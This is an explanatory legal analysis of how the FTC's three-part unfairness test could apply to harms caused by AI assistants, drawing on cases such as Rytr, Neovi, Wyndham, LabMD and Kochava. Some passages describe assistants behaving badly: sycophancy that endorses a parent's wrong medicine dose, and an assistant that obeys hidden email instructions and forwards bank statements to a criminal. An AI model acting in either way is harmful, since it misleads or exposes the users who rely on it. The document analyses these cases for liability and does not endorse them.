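# The FTC's three-part unfairness test applied to harms from AI assistants

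## The federal ban on unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency responsible for consumer protection and, together with the Justice Department, for competition law. Its broadest power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The ban is not specific to any industry or technology, so it covers a tractor manufacturer, a pest-control firm and a company that offers an AI assistant. An AI assistant here means a product built on a language model that converses with users and may also act for them, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a companion app. No general federal statute governs harms to users of AI assistants, so much of their federal protection depends on how broadly "unfair" and "deceptive" are interpreted.

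The ban is in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, at section 45, which also lists businesses that Congress left to other regulators: banks, savings institutions, federal credit unions, airlines, common carriers and meatpackers. Makers of AI assistants are not on that list, but a bank that runs its own customer-service chatbot is. A 2006 amendment extends the ban to practices in foreign commerce that cause, or are likely to cause, reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, so it would cover a companion app run from overseas. The amendment expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

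### The three elements

Since 1994 a further provision, Section 5(n), has limited what the Commission may call unfair. The Commission has no authority to do so unless three conditions hold:

1. The practice causes consumers "substantial injury" or is likely to do so.
2. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided that injury themselves.
3. Any "countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition" do not outweigh the injury.

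A practice is unfair only if it meets all three parts of the test. A grave injury does not qualify if users could easily have avoided it or if the practice brings larger benefits. Because the test covers practices "likely to cause" injury, the Commission can act before anyone is harmed. It judges the company's own conduct in designing, testing, releasing or marketing the product, so a single bad answer from an assistant is at most evidence about that conduct.

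### How the test came about

The FTC Act of 1914 banned only "unfair methods of competition", and Congress added the ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices in 1938. Congress deliberately left "unfair" undefined. A 1914 conference report warned that a Congress that tried to define every unfair practice "would undertake an endless task". For years the Commission barely distinguished between "unfair" and "deceptive". J. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, recounts that until 1964 it described whatever it found offensive as "unfair and deceptive".

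In 1964, when it explained a rule on cigarette advertising and labeling, the Commission listed the factors it considered in deciding whether a practice was unfair: whether it offends public policy, whether it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it causes substantial injury to consumers or to other businesses. Eight years later the Supreme Court quoted the list in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson*, a case about trading stamps. The Commission lost, but the Court seemed to approve the criteria and, as Beales reads its remarks, even to suggest that meeting any one of them was enough. On that reading, the Commission could find a practice unfair because the commissioners thought it immoral, without proving injury or considering what consumers would lose from a ban.

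The Commission tested this freedom in a series of proposed rules. One would have required advertisers of non-prescription drugs to use only the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels, on the theory that the labeling rules expressed a public policy. A proposal on advertising to children did the most harm to the agency. Beales describes it as an attempt to ban all such advertising, while Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, describes narrower limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programs. Both accounts agree on the reaction. In 1978 the Washington Post mocked the agency as a "national nanny". Congress refused to fund the agency, shutting it down for several days, barred it from using unfairness in new rules to restrict advertising, and then went fourteen years without reauthorizing it.

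The Commission tried to recover from the backlash with the Unfairness Statement. In June 1980, Senators Wendell Ford and John Danforth had written to ask how the agency understood its power and whether Congress should confine it to false or deceptive advertising. All five commissioners signed the reply of 17 December 1980, including Michael Pertschuk, the chairman whose ambitions for unfairness had helped provoke the backlash. The FTC (1980) made "unjustified consumer injury" its primary concern and set out the three conditions in nearly their present words. It kept public policy in a smaller role and dropped the "unethical" criterion because it had never relied on it independently, since truly unscrupulous conduct "will almost always injure consumers or violate public policy as well".

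In 1984 the Commission appended the Statement to its decision in *International Harvester*, and in 1994 Congress wrote the test into the Act as Section 5(n). Beales describes this history as the rescue of a power that had been abused. His account is not neutral, since he has long argued for a Commission that protects consumer choice and leaves political judgments to Congress, but Section 5(n) also binds people who disagree with him. To show that an AI companion app is unfair, the Commission therefore has to show an injury to users that meets all three conditions. Accusations that the app is manipulative or that its maker preys on lonely people have no legal weight by themselves, even if most of the public agrees with them.

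### What public policy can still do

Public policy here means the judgments that legislatures and courts have written into law. Section 5(n) lets the Commission treat established policies "as evidence to be considered with all other evidence", but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair.

Under the looser 1980 version, the FTC held that a public policy could occasionally establish unfairness by itself, if it was so clear that separate proof of injury would add nothing. An analogy with the constitutional right to due process had been enough, for example, to condemn a mail-order firm that sued its customers in courts they could not practicably reach. The Commission retreated from this position in a 1982 letter to two other senators, and the 1994 wording ruled it out. Beales takes the statute to bar public policy as an "independent basis" for finding unfairness.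 The statutory word is "primary", which is a little weaker, but the difference should seldom matter because public policy cannot substitute for any of the three required conditions.

If several states required companion apps to break off role-play when a user mentions suicide, the Commission could cite those statutes as evidence that legislatures regard the injury as real and the safeguard as affordable. It would still have to prove the injury. A single state's statute would count for less because, under the Unfairness Statement, the policy should be "widely shared, and not the isolated decision of a single state". Policy can also help the company, since the Commission has reason to reconsider whether a practice does net harm when the law affirmatively allows it.

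### Unfairness and deception

The other half of the ban covers deception. Under the standard it adopted in 1983, the Commission acts against a statement, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" (quoted in the textbook *Chapter 24 Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*). The claim must also be material, meaning that it bears on the decision to buy or use the product. The Commission need not prove that anyone was actually injured (Fair, 2019).

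The Commission took action against DoNotPay for promoting its AI software as a "robot lawyer" comparable to a human professional. Because the fault was in the advertising, the Commission could have won without showing that any customer had lost a case because of the software.

The FTC can bring an unfairness case even when a company's advertising is truthful. For example, a company might make no medical claims for its assistant and display an accurate warning under every conversation that answers may contain mistakes. Its tests of a new version show that the assistant now often gets children's medicine doses wrong by a factor of ten, which the old version did not. The company releases the new version anyway to meet a launch date, and a parent follows one of the wrong answers. The Commission could examine how serious the injury was, whether the parent had any practicable way to avoid it, and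 what users gained from having the new version that week instead of a month later. The Commission would probably find it hardest to argue that the parent could not have avoided the injury, because the company would point to its warning.

The Commission might try to call the silence about the test results a deceptive omission. *International Harvester* shows why that could fail. Fuel could spurt from the company's tractors and explode, and the company had not told its customers. The judge who first heard the case found the silence both deceptive and unfair. The Commission reversed him on deception. Accidents had affected fewer than one tractor in 100,000, so the machines were still fit for ordinary use, and the company had not broken any promise implied by selling them. The Commission agreed with the judge on unfairness because the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost almost nothing,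 and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger.

Two years later, the Commission reached a similar result on very different facts in a case against the pest-control firm Orkin. Orkin had promised customers lifetime termite protection for a fixed annual fee, then raised the fee on about 207,000 contracts. The Commission found the breach unfair even though Orkin had not deceived customers when it signed the contracts. An AI company that sold a subscription on fixed terms and later made them worse for existing customers would face a comparable argument.

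Beales treats deception as a shortcut through the unfairness test. A material falsehood undermines the consumer's choice, consumers can't avoid a harm that the seller has concealed by lying, and lies rarely have benefits worth weighing, so the law doesn't require weighing them against the harm. An agency with limited staff will find this shortcut attractive. Beales complains that in the 1990s the Commission sometimes stretched deception to cover conduct that it should have called unfair, and he warns that "straining to find an implied claim that was never made" can suppress truthful information.

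His warning applies to a proposed policy statement that the Commission announced on 1 July 2026. Under the proposal, AI developers probably deceive users when they steer a model's answers toward goals that users do not expect, without disclosing it. The theory is that companies make an implied claim by marketing their assistants as helpful, which leads consumers to expect the most accurate answers possible. Techdirt, a critic of the proposal, objects that it identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Under an unfairness theory, by contrast, the Commission would have needed to identify an injury first.

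### How a case proceeds

A case normally starts with an investigation, which the FTC usually keeps confidential. The agency can "prosecute any inquiry necessary to its duties" anywhere in the country (FTC, 2025), and it can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and that a proceeding would be in the public interest, they may issue a complaint.

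Many companies settle at this point by agreeing to a consent order, which binds them to stop or change the practice without a court ruling on the Commission's legal theory. A company that contests the complaint gets a hearing within the agency at least thirty days after receiving it. If the Commission finds a violation, it orders the company to cease and desist, and the company has sixty days to ask a federal court of appeals to set the order aside. The court must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them, but the judges make the final decision on what "unfair" means because that is a question of law. The Commission can also skip its own hearing and ask a federal district court for an injunction.

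A first offense with no earlier order or rule in place ordinarily carries no civil penalty. The U.S. Code sets a penalty of up to $10,000, since raised for inflation, for each violation of a final order, and each day of continuing disobedience counts separately. For decades the Commission obtained refunds mainly through Section 13(b) of the Act, but the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision does not authorize monetary relief for consumers over Section 5 violations. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) accepts that the ruling was correct and asks Congress to change the law.

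Whether a company settles or litigates also matters to its competitors. After the Commission wins a cease-and-desist order in a contested case, it can seek penalties from other companies that engage in the same practice knowing it is unlawful. Congress excluded consent orders from this power in 1994. A settlement with one chatbot maker therefore shows the others what the Commission objects to, but it does not bind them or establish that the practice was unfair.

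### The Commission and the states

Only the FTC enforces Section 5, apart from some penalty suits that the Attorney General brings for violations of FTC orders. An injured user can complain to the agency but cannot sue under the section. Very few people therefore decide which cases to bring. The Commission has five seats. The President nominates the commissioners, the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

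In early December 2026, only two of the seats are filled. The FTC lists Andrew Ferguson, the chairman, and Mark Meador, both Republicans. President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in *Trump v. Slaughter* (MediaPost, *SCOTUS Allows Trump To Oust FTC Members*, 2026). A third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, left to become U.S. attorney for Utah. The first nominee for her seat withdrew after months without confirmation, and the administration turned to Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection bureau (Dayen, *Former Subprime Auto Lender Tapped for FTC*, 2026). His Senate hearing was scheduled for 1 December (Godoy, *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, 2026). The administration wants him confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

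States have their own consumer protection statutes, many modeled on Section 5. Most let injured consumers sue for deceptive practices, and some also allow suits over unfair practices, but the tests for unfairness vary. North Carolina based its statute on Section 5, yet Sawchak (2012) found that its courts judged unfairness by a list of adjectives, largely the ones the FTC abandoned in 1980, without asking whether the plaintiff could have avoided the injury. He thought the results were unpredictable and urged the courts to adopt the federal avoidability condition. The difference could decide a case brought by a user who relied on an assistant's bad advice, because a company's warning would matter less under a test without that condition.

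It is uncertain how much room the states will keep. In the days after *Slaughter*, the Commission asserted in an AI policy statement that Section 5 could override certain state AI laws. In the same statement, it conceded that the FTC Act has no express provision to that effect, as Branch (2026) points out in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*.

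## Which company practice caused the harm

The Commission has to begin an unfairness case by identifying the practice it objects to. When an AI assistant gives wrong answers, the practice is whatever the company did, or neglected to do, that made them more common or more dangerous. A single wrong answer is not enough, since nobody at the company wrote or approved it and the next person to ask the same question may get a correct one. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) similarly argues that developers' design decisions and the steps they take to limit harm both change the analysis of legal responsibility for what models write.

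The Commission has some freedom in how it describes the practice, and the description affects the rest of the case. In *International Harvester* it condemned the company's silence about the fuel hazard, so it had to weigh only the small cost of a warning. If it had condemned the tractor's design, it would have had to weigh the cost of a redesign.

### Five practices the Commission could charge

In the earlier example of the assistant that gets children's medicine doses wrong, the most direct charge is that the company released a model with a known defect. The Commission would need the company's test results. It would also need a baseline, such as an older version that got the doses right, because all models make some mistakes, and developers know this.

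The Commission could instead charge the company with training the model to win users' approval. Developers commonly train models to produce more of the answers people rate highly. People often like answers that agree with them, so this training can cause sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The assistant might then endorse the dose that a worried parent suggests. Tracing one child's injury to this training would be hard. The Commission would probably have to compare the model with one trained differently and show that the approval-trained model made dangerous errors more often.

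A company that tested too little may not have known about the dosing errors. *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, which Slaughter wrote while she was a commissioner, classes inadequate testing as a design flaw, along with faulty inputs and faulty conclusions. The Commission would have to show that a reasonable test would have exposed the errors.

The last two charges concern how the company responded to what it knew. It may have failed to warn parents that the assistant was unreliable on doses in particular, or failed to act on known harm by leaving the model unchanged after reports of poisoned children came in.

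| Practice | Injury that counts | What users could have done | Benefits the company would claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with a known defect | Errors beyond those of the older version | Little, without seeing the test results | Users got the new version sooner |
| Training toward user approval | Extra errors caused by agreeing with users | Little, if flattery looks like honest confirmation | A more pleasant and often more helpful assistant |
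| Skimping on tests | Errors that a reasonable test would have caught | Little, since users cannot run the tests | Lower costs and a faster release |
| Failing to warn | Injuries that a specific warning would have prevented | The company would point to its general warning | Few, since a warning is cheap |
| Failing to act on known harm | Injuries after the company learned of the problem | More, if the problem was widely reported | Uninterrupted service and no repair costs |

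The benefits a company can count depend heavily on how broadly the Commission defines the practice. If the practice is "offering an AI assistant", the company can count everything the assistant does for its users. If it is "releasing this version before fixing the dosing errors", the company can count only what users gained from the earlier launch. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the researcher Solon Barocas favor the narrower approach in their work on discriminatory AI. The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) summarizes their argument that the overall benefit of a product need not excuse the harm that a particular feature causes. But a narrow definition also requires the Commission to show that the particular decision, rather than the product's ordinary errors, caused the injury.

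In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reviewed 283 reported AI failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorted them into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after release, and misleading claims about what a product could do. They argue that a product that does not work should not be on the market, so there is no need to weigh its pros and cons. This argument would suit a case against software that supposedly detects criminality from a face, but it rarely suits one against a current AI assistant, which may give a dangerous answer about medicine and still be useful for most of what people ask.

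The Commission can base a complaint on several practices together. In its case against the hotel company Wyndham, it listed failures involving passwords, firewalls, outside vendors and monitoring, and alleged that "taken together" they exposed customers' data. A complaint about the dosing errors could likewise combine inadequate testing, a rushed release and a slow response to complaints.

### Harm that someone else completes

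An AI company could answer any of these charges by blaming a criminal who misused the product, or the user who typed the question and chose to follow the answer. Judge McKeown (2010), writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, rejected this kind of defense in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc*.

From 2000 to 2006, Neovi ran Qchex, a website that created and sent checks. A user registered with a name and an email address, entered a bank account number and named a payee. For most of that time, Qchex did not verify that the account belonged to the user, so anyone with a stranger's account details could draw checks on that account. Qchex eventually froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks totaling more than $402 million, over half the value of all checks drawn through the site. The victims included Goldman Sachs and the FTC.

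Qchex argued that it had not created the checks, because nothing could happen "without user input". McKeown replied that by the same reasoning, a publishing house could deny creating books because authors supply the words. Users also could not have made the checks without the company's software, so Qchex's logic would mean that nobody had made them. At most, the company and its users had both contributed, and "a single violation of the Act may have more than one perpetrator".

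The Commission had to prove only that the injury was a predictable consequence of what Qchex did, not that Qchex knew of the harm. The evidence went well beyond this, since Qchex had received hundreds of letters and thousands of calls about unauthorized checks, and its president testified that the company had expected fraudulent use from the beginning. In 2005 Qchex began verifying new users' bank accounts by depositing a few cents and asking the user to report the amount. But it verified only one account per user and exempted checks sent by email, and the program ended within about a year.

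McKeown emphasized that Qchex was liable for harming consumers "through its own deeds", by creating and delivering unverified checks, and not for aiding and abetting the fraudsters. The court took no position on whether the Act also covers aiding and abetting. It upheld an order for Qchex to give up $535,358 in revenue, a remedy the Supreme Court later removed in *AMG*.

The maker of an AI assistant would have trouble arguing that the user caused a wrong answer by typing the prompt, since its model produced the text much as Qchex's software produced the checks. The company could still argue that the harm was reasonably avoidable because the user decided to act on the answer.

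In the Third Circuit case *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham argued that it was itself the victim of a crime. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The Commission alleged that they took payment card data from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the complaint, Wyndham let its hotels store card details in readable text, and the user name and password for at least one hotel's system were both "micros". After the first attack, Wyndham failed to monitor its network for the malware the hackers had used, and they used it again.

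In Wyndham's case, the court held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if its conduct was not the most immediate cause. The court could think of no authority for Wyndham's argument that a business does not treat customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business. Wyndham had not claimed that the attacks were unforeseeable, and the court thought such a claim would be especially implausible for the second and third attacks.

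*Neovi* is the stronger precedent because the Commission won it on evidence. In *Wyndham*, the company had asked the court to dismiss the case at the outset, so the judges had to assume the allegations were true. They also declined to decide whether the Commission had properly pleaded each element of unfairness.

The reasoning in *Wyndham* would matter for assistants that act on a user's behalf. Suppose a criminal sends someone an email with hidden instructions, and the person's assistant reads them and forwards bank statements to the criminal. If the developer knew about such attacks and left the assistant open to them, the criminal's involvement would probably not excuse the developer.

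### The Rytr case

The Commission applied the unfairness test to a generative AI product in 2024 and reversed itself the next year. Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blogs and story plots. In April 2021 it added one for testimonials and reviews. A user chose a tone, typed a product name or some keywords, and received up to three versions. A subscriber could generate unlimited text for $29 a month.

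The FTC's *Complaint* describes a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". Rytr's tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat. Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. In December 2022, one subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, about 1,260 a day.

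The Commission alleged that offering this service was unfair. Fake reviews would lead shoppers to waste money and would take sales from honest businesses. Shoppers could not avoid the injury because the reviews looked authentic, and the service had "no or de minimis" legitimate use that could outweigh it.

A separate count relied on means-and-instrumentalities liability, under which a company violates Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive consumers. The doctrine dates from a 1922 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, about a manufacturer that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The retailers knew the labels were false, but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible.

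Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer any service that generates reviews. Commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented in statements printed in the Federal Register's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024).

On unfairness, Holyoak considered the injury speculative because the Commission had not alleged that anyone had posted a review from Rytr. She thought the majority had mistaken a drafting aid for a machine that produced finished reviews. A dog owner, for example, might read the draft about the shampoo, remember that the dog had actually shed more, and write a more useful review. Holyoak also thought the majority had ignored the value of a subscription that gave customers unlimited use of more than 40 tools.

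Ferguson, now the chairman, accepted the means and instrumentalities theory for products with no real use except deception, and for misleading sales material that a supplier passes down the supply chain. For a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, he would require proof that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. Without that requirement, he argued, the Commission could prosecute the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He also thought that punishing a company for a product that helps people write could endanger free speech.

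Two consumer groups defended the settlement in public comments. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that Rytr had designed the tool so that fake reviews were by far its most likely use. Truth in Advertising (2024) pointed out that customers did not have to enter anything about their own experience of a product. These points work better against Ferguson's objection than Holyoak's. They show that the tool, unlike a pencil, could invent a satisfied customer, but the tool's design is not evidence that anyone posted its reviews.

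In December 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only commissioners voting, set the settlement aside. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they rejected both counts. Their reasoning on unfairness, together with their reason for withdrawing the settlement, runs as follows:

1. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury.
2. The 2024 complaint contained no allegation that anyone had published a false review from Rytr.
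3. The Commission had therefore failed to plead an injury or a likely injury, and the claim failed as a matter of law.
4. Unfairness also requires that benefits not outweigh the injury, but the Commission had asserted without evidence that the tool had almost no legitimate use.
5. Its own description contradicted that assertion, because a tool that writes detailed reviews quickly is useful. Consumers generally benefit from new tools, even though almost all tools have illegal uses too.
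6. Since Rytr had not broken the law, the settlement protected nobody. It also burdened AI innovation, contrary to President Trump's executive order on AI and his AI Action Plan, so the public interest required the Commission to withdraw it.

The weakest part of the commissioners' reasoning is the inference that injury was unlikely because no reviews had been published. They raised the lack of publication when they rejected the means-and-instrumentalities count, but their discussion of unfairness did not explain why it made injury unlikely. Section 5(n) covers likely injury, and it is hard to see why anyone would generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month without meaning to post them. Holyoak herself had acknowledged in a footnote that some of the high-volume examples seemed likely to have been fake if used.

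The commissioners had a stronger argument when they objected that the majority had not investigated the benefits. The complaint gave figures for heavy users but none for subscribers who wrote one or two honest reviews. Yet the commissioners offered no figures of their own. They also said the complaint acknowledged that Rytr could produce an "editable first draft", although it describes only users copying and posting the text.

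The reversal has limited legal weight. Rytr consented to it, so neither party defended the original complaint, and no court reviewed either decision. The commissioners also did not discuss *Neovi*, where the Commission had won without proving actual knowledge. The cases can be reconciled on their facts, since thousands of Qchex's victims had complained, whereas the Commission identified no victim of a Rytr review.

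### How far Rytr applies to AI assistants

Rytr's supposed victims were shoppers who had never used the product. They could be harmed only if a subscriber generated a false review and posted it, and a shopper believed it. When an assistant gives a parent the wrong dose for a child, the parent relies on the output directly. Because no dishonest customer is involved, the Commission does not need means-and-instrumentalities liability or proof that the company knew what a customer intended. If the child is hospitalized because of that dose, the injury is also evidence that the output was used.

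Ferguson's comparison with pencils is also weaker here, because the assistant recommends a dose and a pencil cannot. The company would adapt Holyoak's account of a drafting aid, saying that its answers are starting points that users should check before they act. It would argue that parents could therefore have avoided the injury.

The reasoning about benefits in Rytr would apply almost unchanged to a case where an AI assistant injured a user. A company would cite Rytr to argue that new tools are valuable in general and that the Commission needs evidence before it dismisses that value. The commissioners' concern for AI innovation would also apply, at least when they decide whether to bring a case. Still, an injury to a user fits the current leadership's stated priorities better than Rytr did. When the FTC announced the reversal, Mufarrige, its consumer protection chief, said the agency was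 targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm".

*Rytr* matters most when an assistant's user is the wrongdoer, such as someone who uses it to write romance scam messages. It also bears on companies that supply models to other businesses. If a startup builds a companion app on another company's model and the app encourages users to harm themselves, the startup is responsible for its own practices. The Commission would have a much stronger case against the supplier if it could show that the supplier kept providing the model after receiving reports about the app. This evidence would satisfy Ferguson's knowledge requirement, and both companies could be liable under *Neovi*.

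### Careless development as an unfair practice

*Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (Selbst and Barocas, 2023) makes a broader case for using unfairness against AI companies, focusing on discrimination. Civil rights statutes mostly cover particular decisions, such as hiring and lending, and particular decision-makers. They often don't cover the vendor that sold the software, or a phone whose face recognition works worse for some groups of customers. Section 5 has no such limits, and it can also reach business practices that promote discrimination without being discriminatory themselves.

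Selbst and Barocas propose that the Commission judge discriminatory AI the way it has judged data security. Over two decades, it published guidance and settled a series of cases, until companies could infer which precautions it expected. It asked whether a company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk, and did not treat every breach as a violation.

The same argument extends to AI assistants. Developers choose what to train a model on, what to reward, what to test and when to intervene, and those choices predictably raise or lower the risk to users. A developer's careless testing of medical answers can be an unfair practice if a hotel company's careless handling of passwords can be one.

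The main objection is that this would turn a consumer protection statute into a general law of negligence, the rule that people must take reasonable care not to injure others. Wyndham raised it in 2015, arguing that if the Commission could police data security, it could also regulate the locks on hotel room doors and sue supermarkets that are "sloppy about sweeping up banana peels". The Third Circuit called this alarmist and replied that a supermarket should hardly be immune from liability if it left so many peels around that 619,000 customers fell.

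In its reply, the court offered only the scale of the harm as a limit. It also gave the objection some support by citing a standard summary of negligence law to explain why Wyndham could be responsible for the hackers' crimes.

Section 5(n) limits liability better than negligence law does. In most states, a victim's own carelessness only reduces the damages in a negligence suit, but a claim under Section 5(n) fails if consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury. Injured users also cannot sue under Section 5. Unfairness is broader than negligence in one respect, because the Commission can act before anyone is hurt.

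The objection is strongest against a charge that a company tested too little, because someone has to decide how much testing is enough. In 2008, hotels could follow familiar precautions such as firewalls and hard-to-guess passwords. AI developers have no equally settled standard for how many medical questions to test or how much sycophancy to tolerate, so they could argue that they lacked fair notice of what the Commission expected. A charge that a company failed to act on known harm avoids most of this difficulty. If a company has hundreds of complaints about tenfold dosing errors and a fix it could apply in a day, the Commission can explain what the company should have done without a general theory of careful AI development.

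## What counts as substantial injury

The Commission must show that a practice has caused substantial injury or is likely to. Section 5(n) does not define "substantial injury", so courts and the Commission still rely on the Unfairness Statement, which excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms" and describes the kinds of harm that usually qualify.

The usual injury is a loss of money. One of the FTC's examples was the Holland Furnace Company, whose servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. "Unwarranted health and safety risks" can also qualify. In 1973, Philip Morris settled a case over distributing free sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. The FTC added that it might stay out of health and safety matters that belong primarily to another agency. It might therefore leave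 an AI product sold to diagnose disease to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

In a footnote, the FTC wrote that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people" or "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". Orkin's 207,000 fee increases fit the first description. An assistant's mistake that cost a million users five dollars each would fit it too, if the Commission could trace those losses to one practice.

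### Emotional harm

Under the Unfairness Statement, emotional impact and other "more subjective types of harm" do not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC's example was an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. Emotional effects "might possibly be considered" only in "an extreme case" in which "tangible injury could be clearly demonstrated", and the FTC cited the federal ban on debt collectors' harassing late-night calls as a comparison. Similarly, according to a 1993 Senate report on the bill that became Section 5(n), subjective harm "alone" was not meant to be enough.

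The exception for emotional effects is puzzling, because a practice that causes tangible injury may be unfair even if its emotional effects are not counted. The exception is probably most useful for measuring the whole injury. If a companion app's behavior contributes to a breakdown that puts the user in hospital for two weeks, the Commission could count the user's distress along with the illness and the bills. If the app only makes the user miserable, the exception does not apply.

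Courts disagree about whether intangible harms that are not purely emotional, such as the exposure of a person's medical records, count as substantial injury. They also disagree about how probable an injury must be to be "likely". The main cases on both questions, *LabMD* and *Kochava*, concern privacy, but their reasoning would also apply to AI assistants.

### LabMD and the meaning of "likely"

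LabMD, a laboratory, tested patients' samples for cancer. In 2005 its billing manager installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on a work computer to download music and videos. The program exposed a 1,718-page file containing the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a data security firm, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were downloading the file too. When LabMD refused, Tiversa passed the file to the FTC.

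The agency's administrative law judge dismissed the case in 2015. There was no proof that anyone had downloaded the file except Tiversa, which had shared it with a researcher. According to Cooley's *FTC Enforcement Powers Limited in LabMD Data Security Case*, the judge also held that patients' embarrassment was only a "subjective harm" without proof of a tangible injury as well.

The commissioners voted 3–0 in July 2016 to reverse the judge. According to the FTC's announcement, they held that disclosing sensitive medical information is "in and of itself a substantial injury". They also found that LabMD was likely to cause further injury, such as medical identity theft, because it had left the file open to millions of LimeWire users for 11 months.

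To reach this second finding, the commissioners took "likely" to mean a significant risk. A small chance of a very large injury could be enough. WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision, Articulates Standard for Substantial Injury* notes that they relied on *International Harvester*, where accidents were very rare but could kill or disfigure. AGG's *FTC Establishes a Low Bar for Consumer Harm in Data Security Cases* reports that they also judged the risk as it stood when the practice occurred. On this approach, a company that skipped its medical safety tests could not defend itself by showing that nobody followed its assistant's dangerous answers.

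*International Harvester* supports the commissioners less than it seems to, because the company's failure to warn about its tractors had already led to people being burned. Nobody needed to decide whether injury was likely. In *LabMD*, by contrast, the Commission could not identify any patient who had suffered identity theft or physical harm.

LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, which suspended the Commission's order while it considered the case. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), three judges doubted that the patients' intangible harm could count as substantial injury. They also rejected the Commission's reading of "likely", writing that the word must mean something like "probable" or "reasonably expected". They said it need not mean a high probability, but it cannot cover "something that has a low likelihood".

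The judges were ruling on a request to pause the FTC's order, so LabMD only had to raise a serious legal question. The court's final decision two years later settled neither point, because Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's practice was unfair and struck down the order for a different reason. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had already accepted "a significant risk of concrete harm" as substantial injury in *Neovi*, and a federal judge in Idaho developed that standard in *Kochava*.

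### Kochava and the need for evidence of risk

Kochava, a data broker, sold location records from mobile phones. Each record included a device ID, so a buyer could follow a phone from a medical clinic to the house where it was kept overnight. The FTC sued in 2022 and argued both that buyers could use the data to stigmatize, discriminate against or attack people, and that the loss of privacy was itself an injury.

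In May 2023, Judge Lynn Winmill of the District of Idaho dismissed the first version of the FTC's complaint in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava Inc*. Winmill agreed that exposing people to a significant risk of attack or discrimination could injure them. But the FTC had alleged only that these things "could" happen, without saying how likely they were.

On privacy, Winmill reasoned that "injury" in law means the invasion of a legally protected interest, whether or not the harm is tangible. Many statutes and court decisions protect privacy, so invading it can be an injury. But he found that the invasion the FTC described was not severe enough to be substantial. Buyers had to infer private facts from a phone's movements and could lawfully learn much of the same information in other ways, and the FTC had not estimated how many people the buyers might identify.

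The FTC then added allegations that Kochava also sold profiles of more than 300 million people, with up to 300 pieces of information on each. It also described people who had suffered harm after other companies disclosed similar data. Kochava objected that none of these examples involved its own data. In the District of Idaho's *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc* (2024), Judge Winmill replied that harm from similar data made harm from Kochava's data more likely, and let the case proceed.

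Kochava tried again a year later, citing law professor Douglas Meal's article *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* to argue that the 1993 Senate report limits the Commission to tangible injuries. The article challenges Winmill's ruling on intangible harm and his equation of "likely" with "significant risk." Winmill rejected Kochava's argument in the District of Idaho's *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc.* (2025) because the report excludes subjective harms, and a loss of privacy is intangible but not merely a feeling.

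Winmill has the stronger textual argument, since Congress wrote "substantial" rather than "tangible". The meaning of "likely" is less settled. In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit had to accept any reasonable FTC reading of the statute. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, so judges will now decide for themselves what the word means. Winmill said *Loper Bright* changed nothing in *Kochava*, because the earlier rulings had not deferred to the FTC.

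The case ended without a trial, so Winmill's rulings show what the FTC must allege to get a case started but not how much evidence it would need to win. In May 2026 the parties proposed a settlement that would ban Kochava from selling data about sensitive locations without people's consent (Bloomberg Government, *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data*, 2026). Kochava did not admit or deny the allegations (Willkie, 2026).

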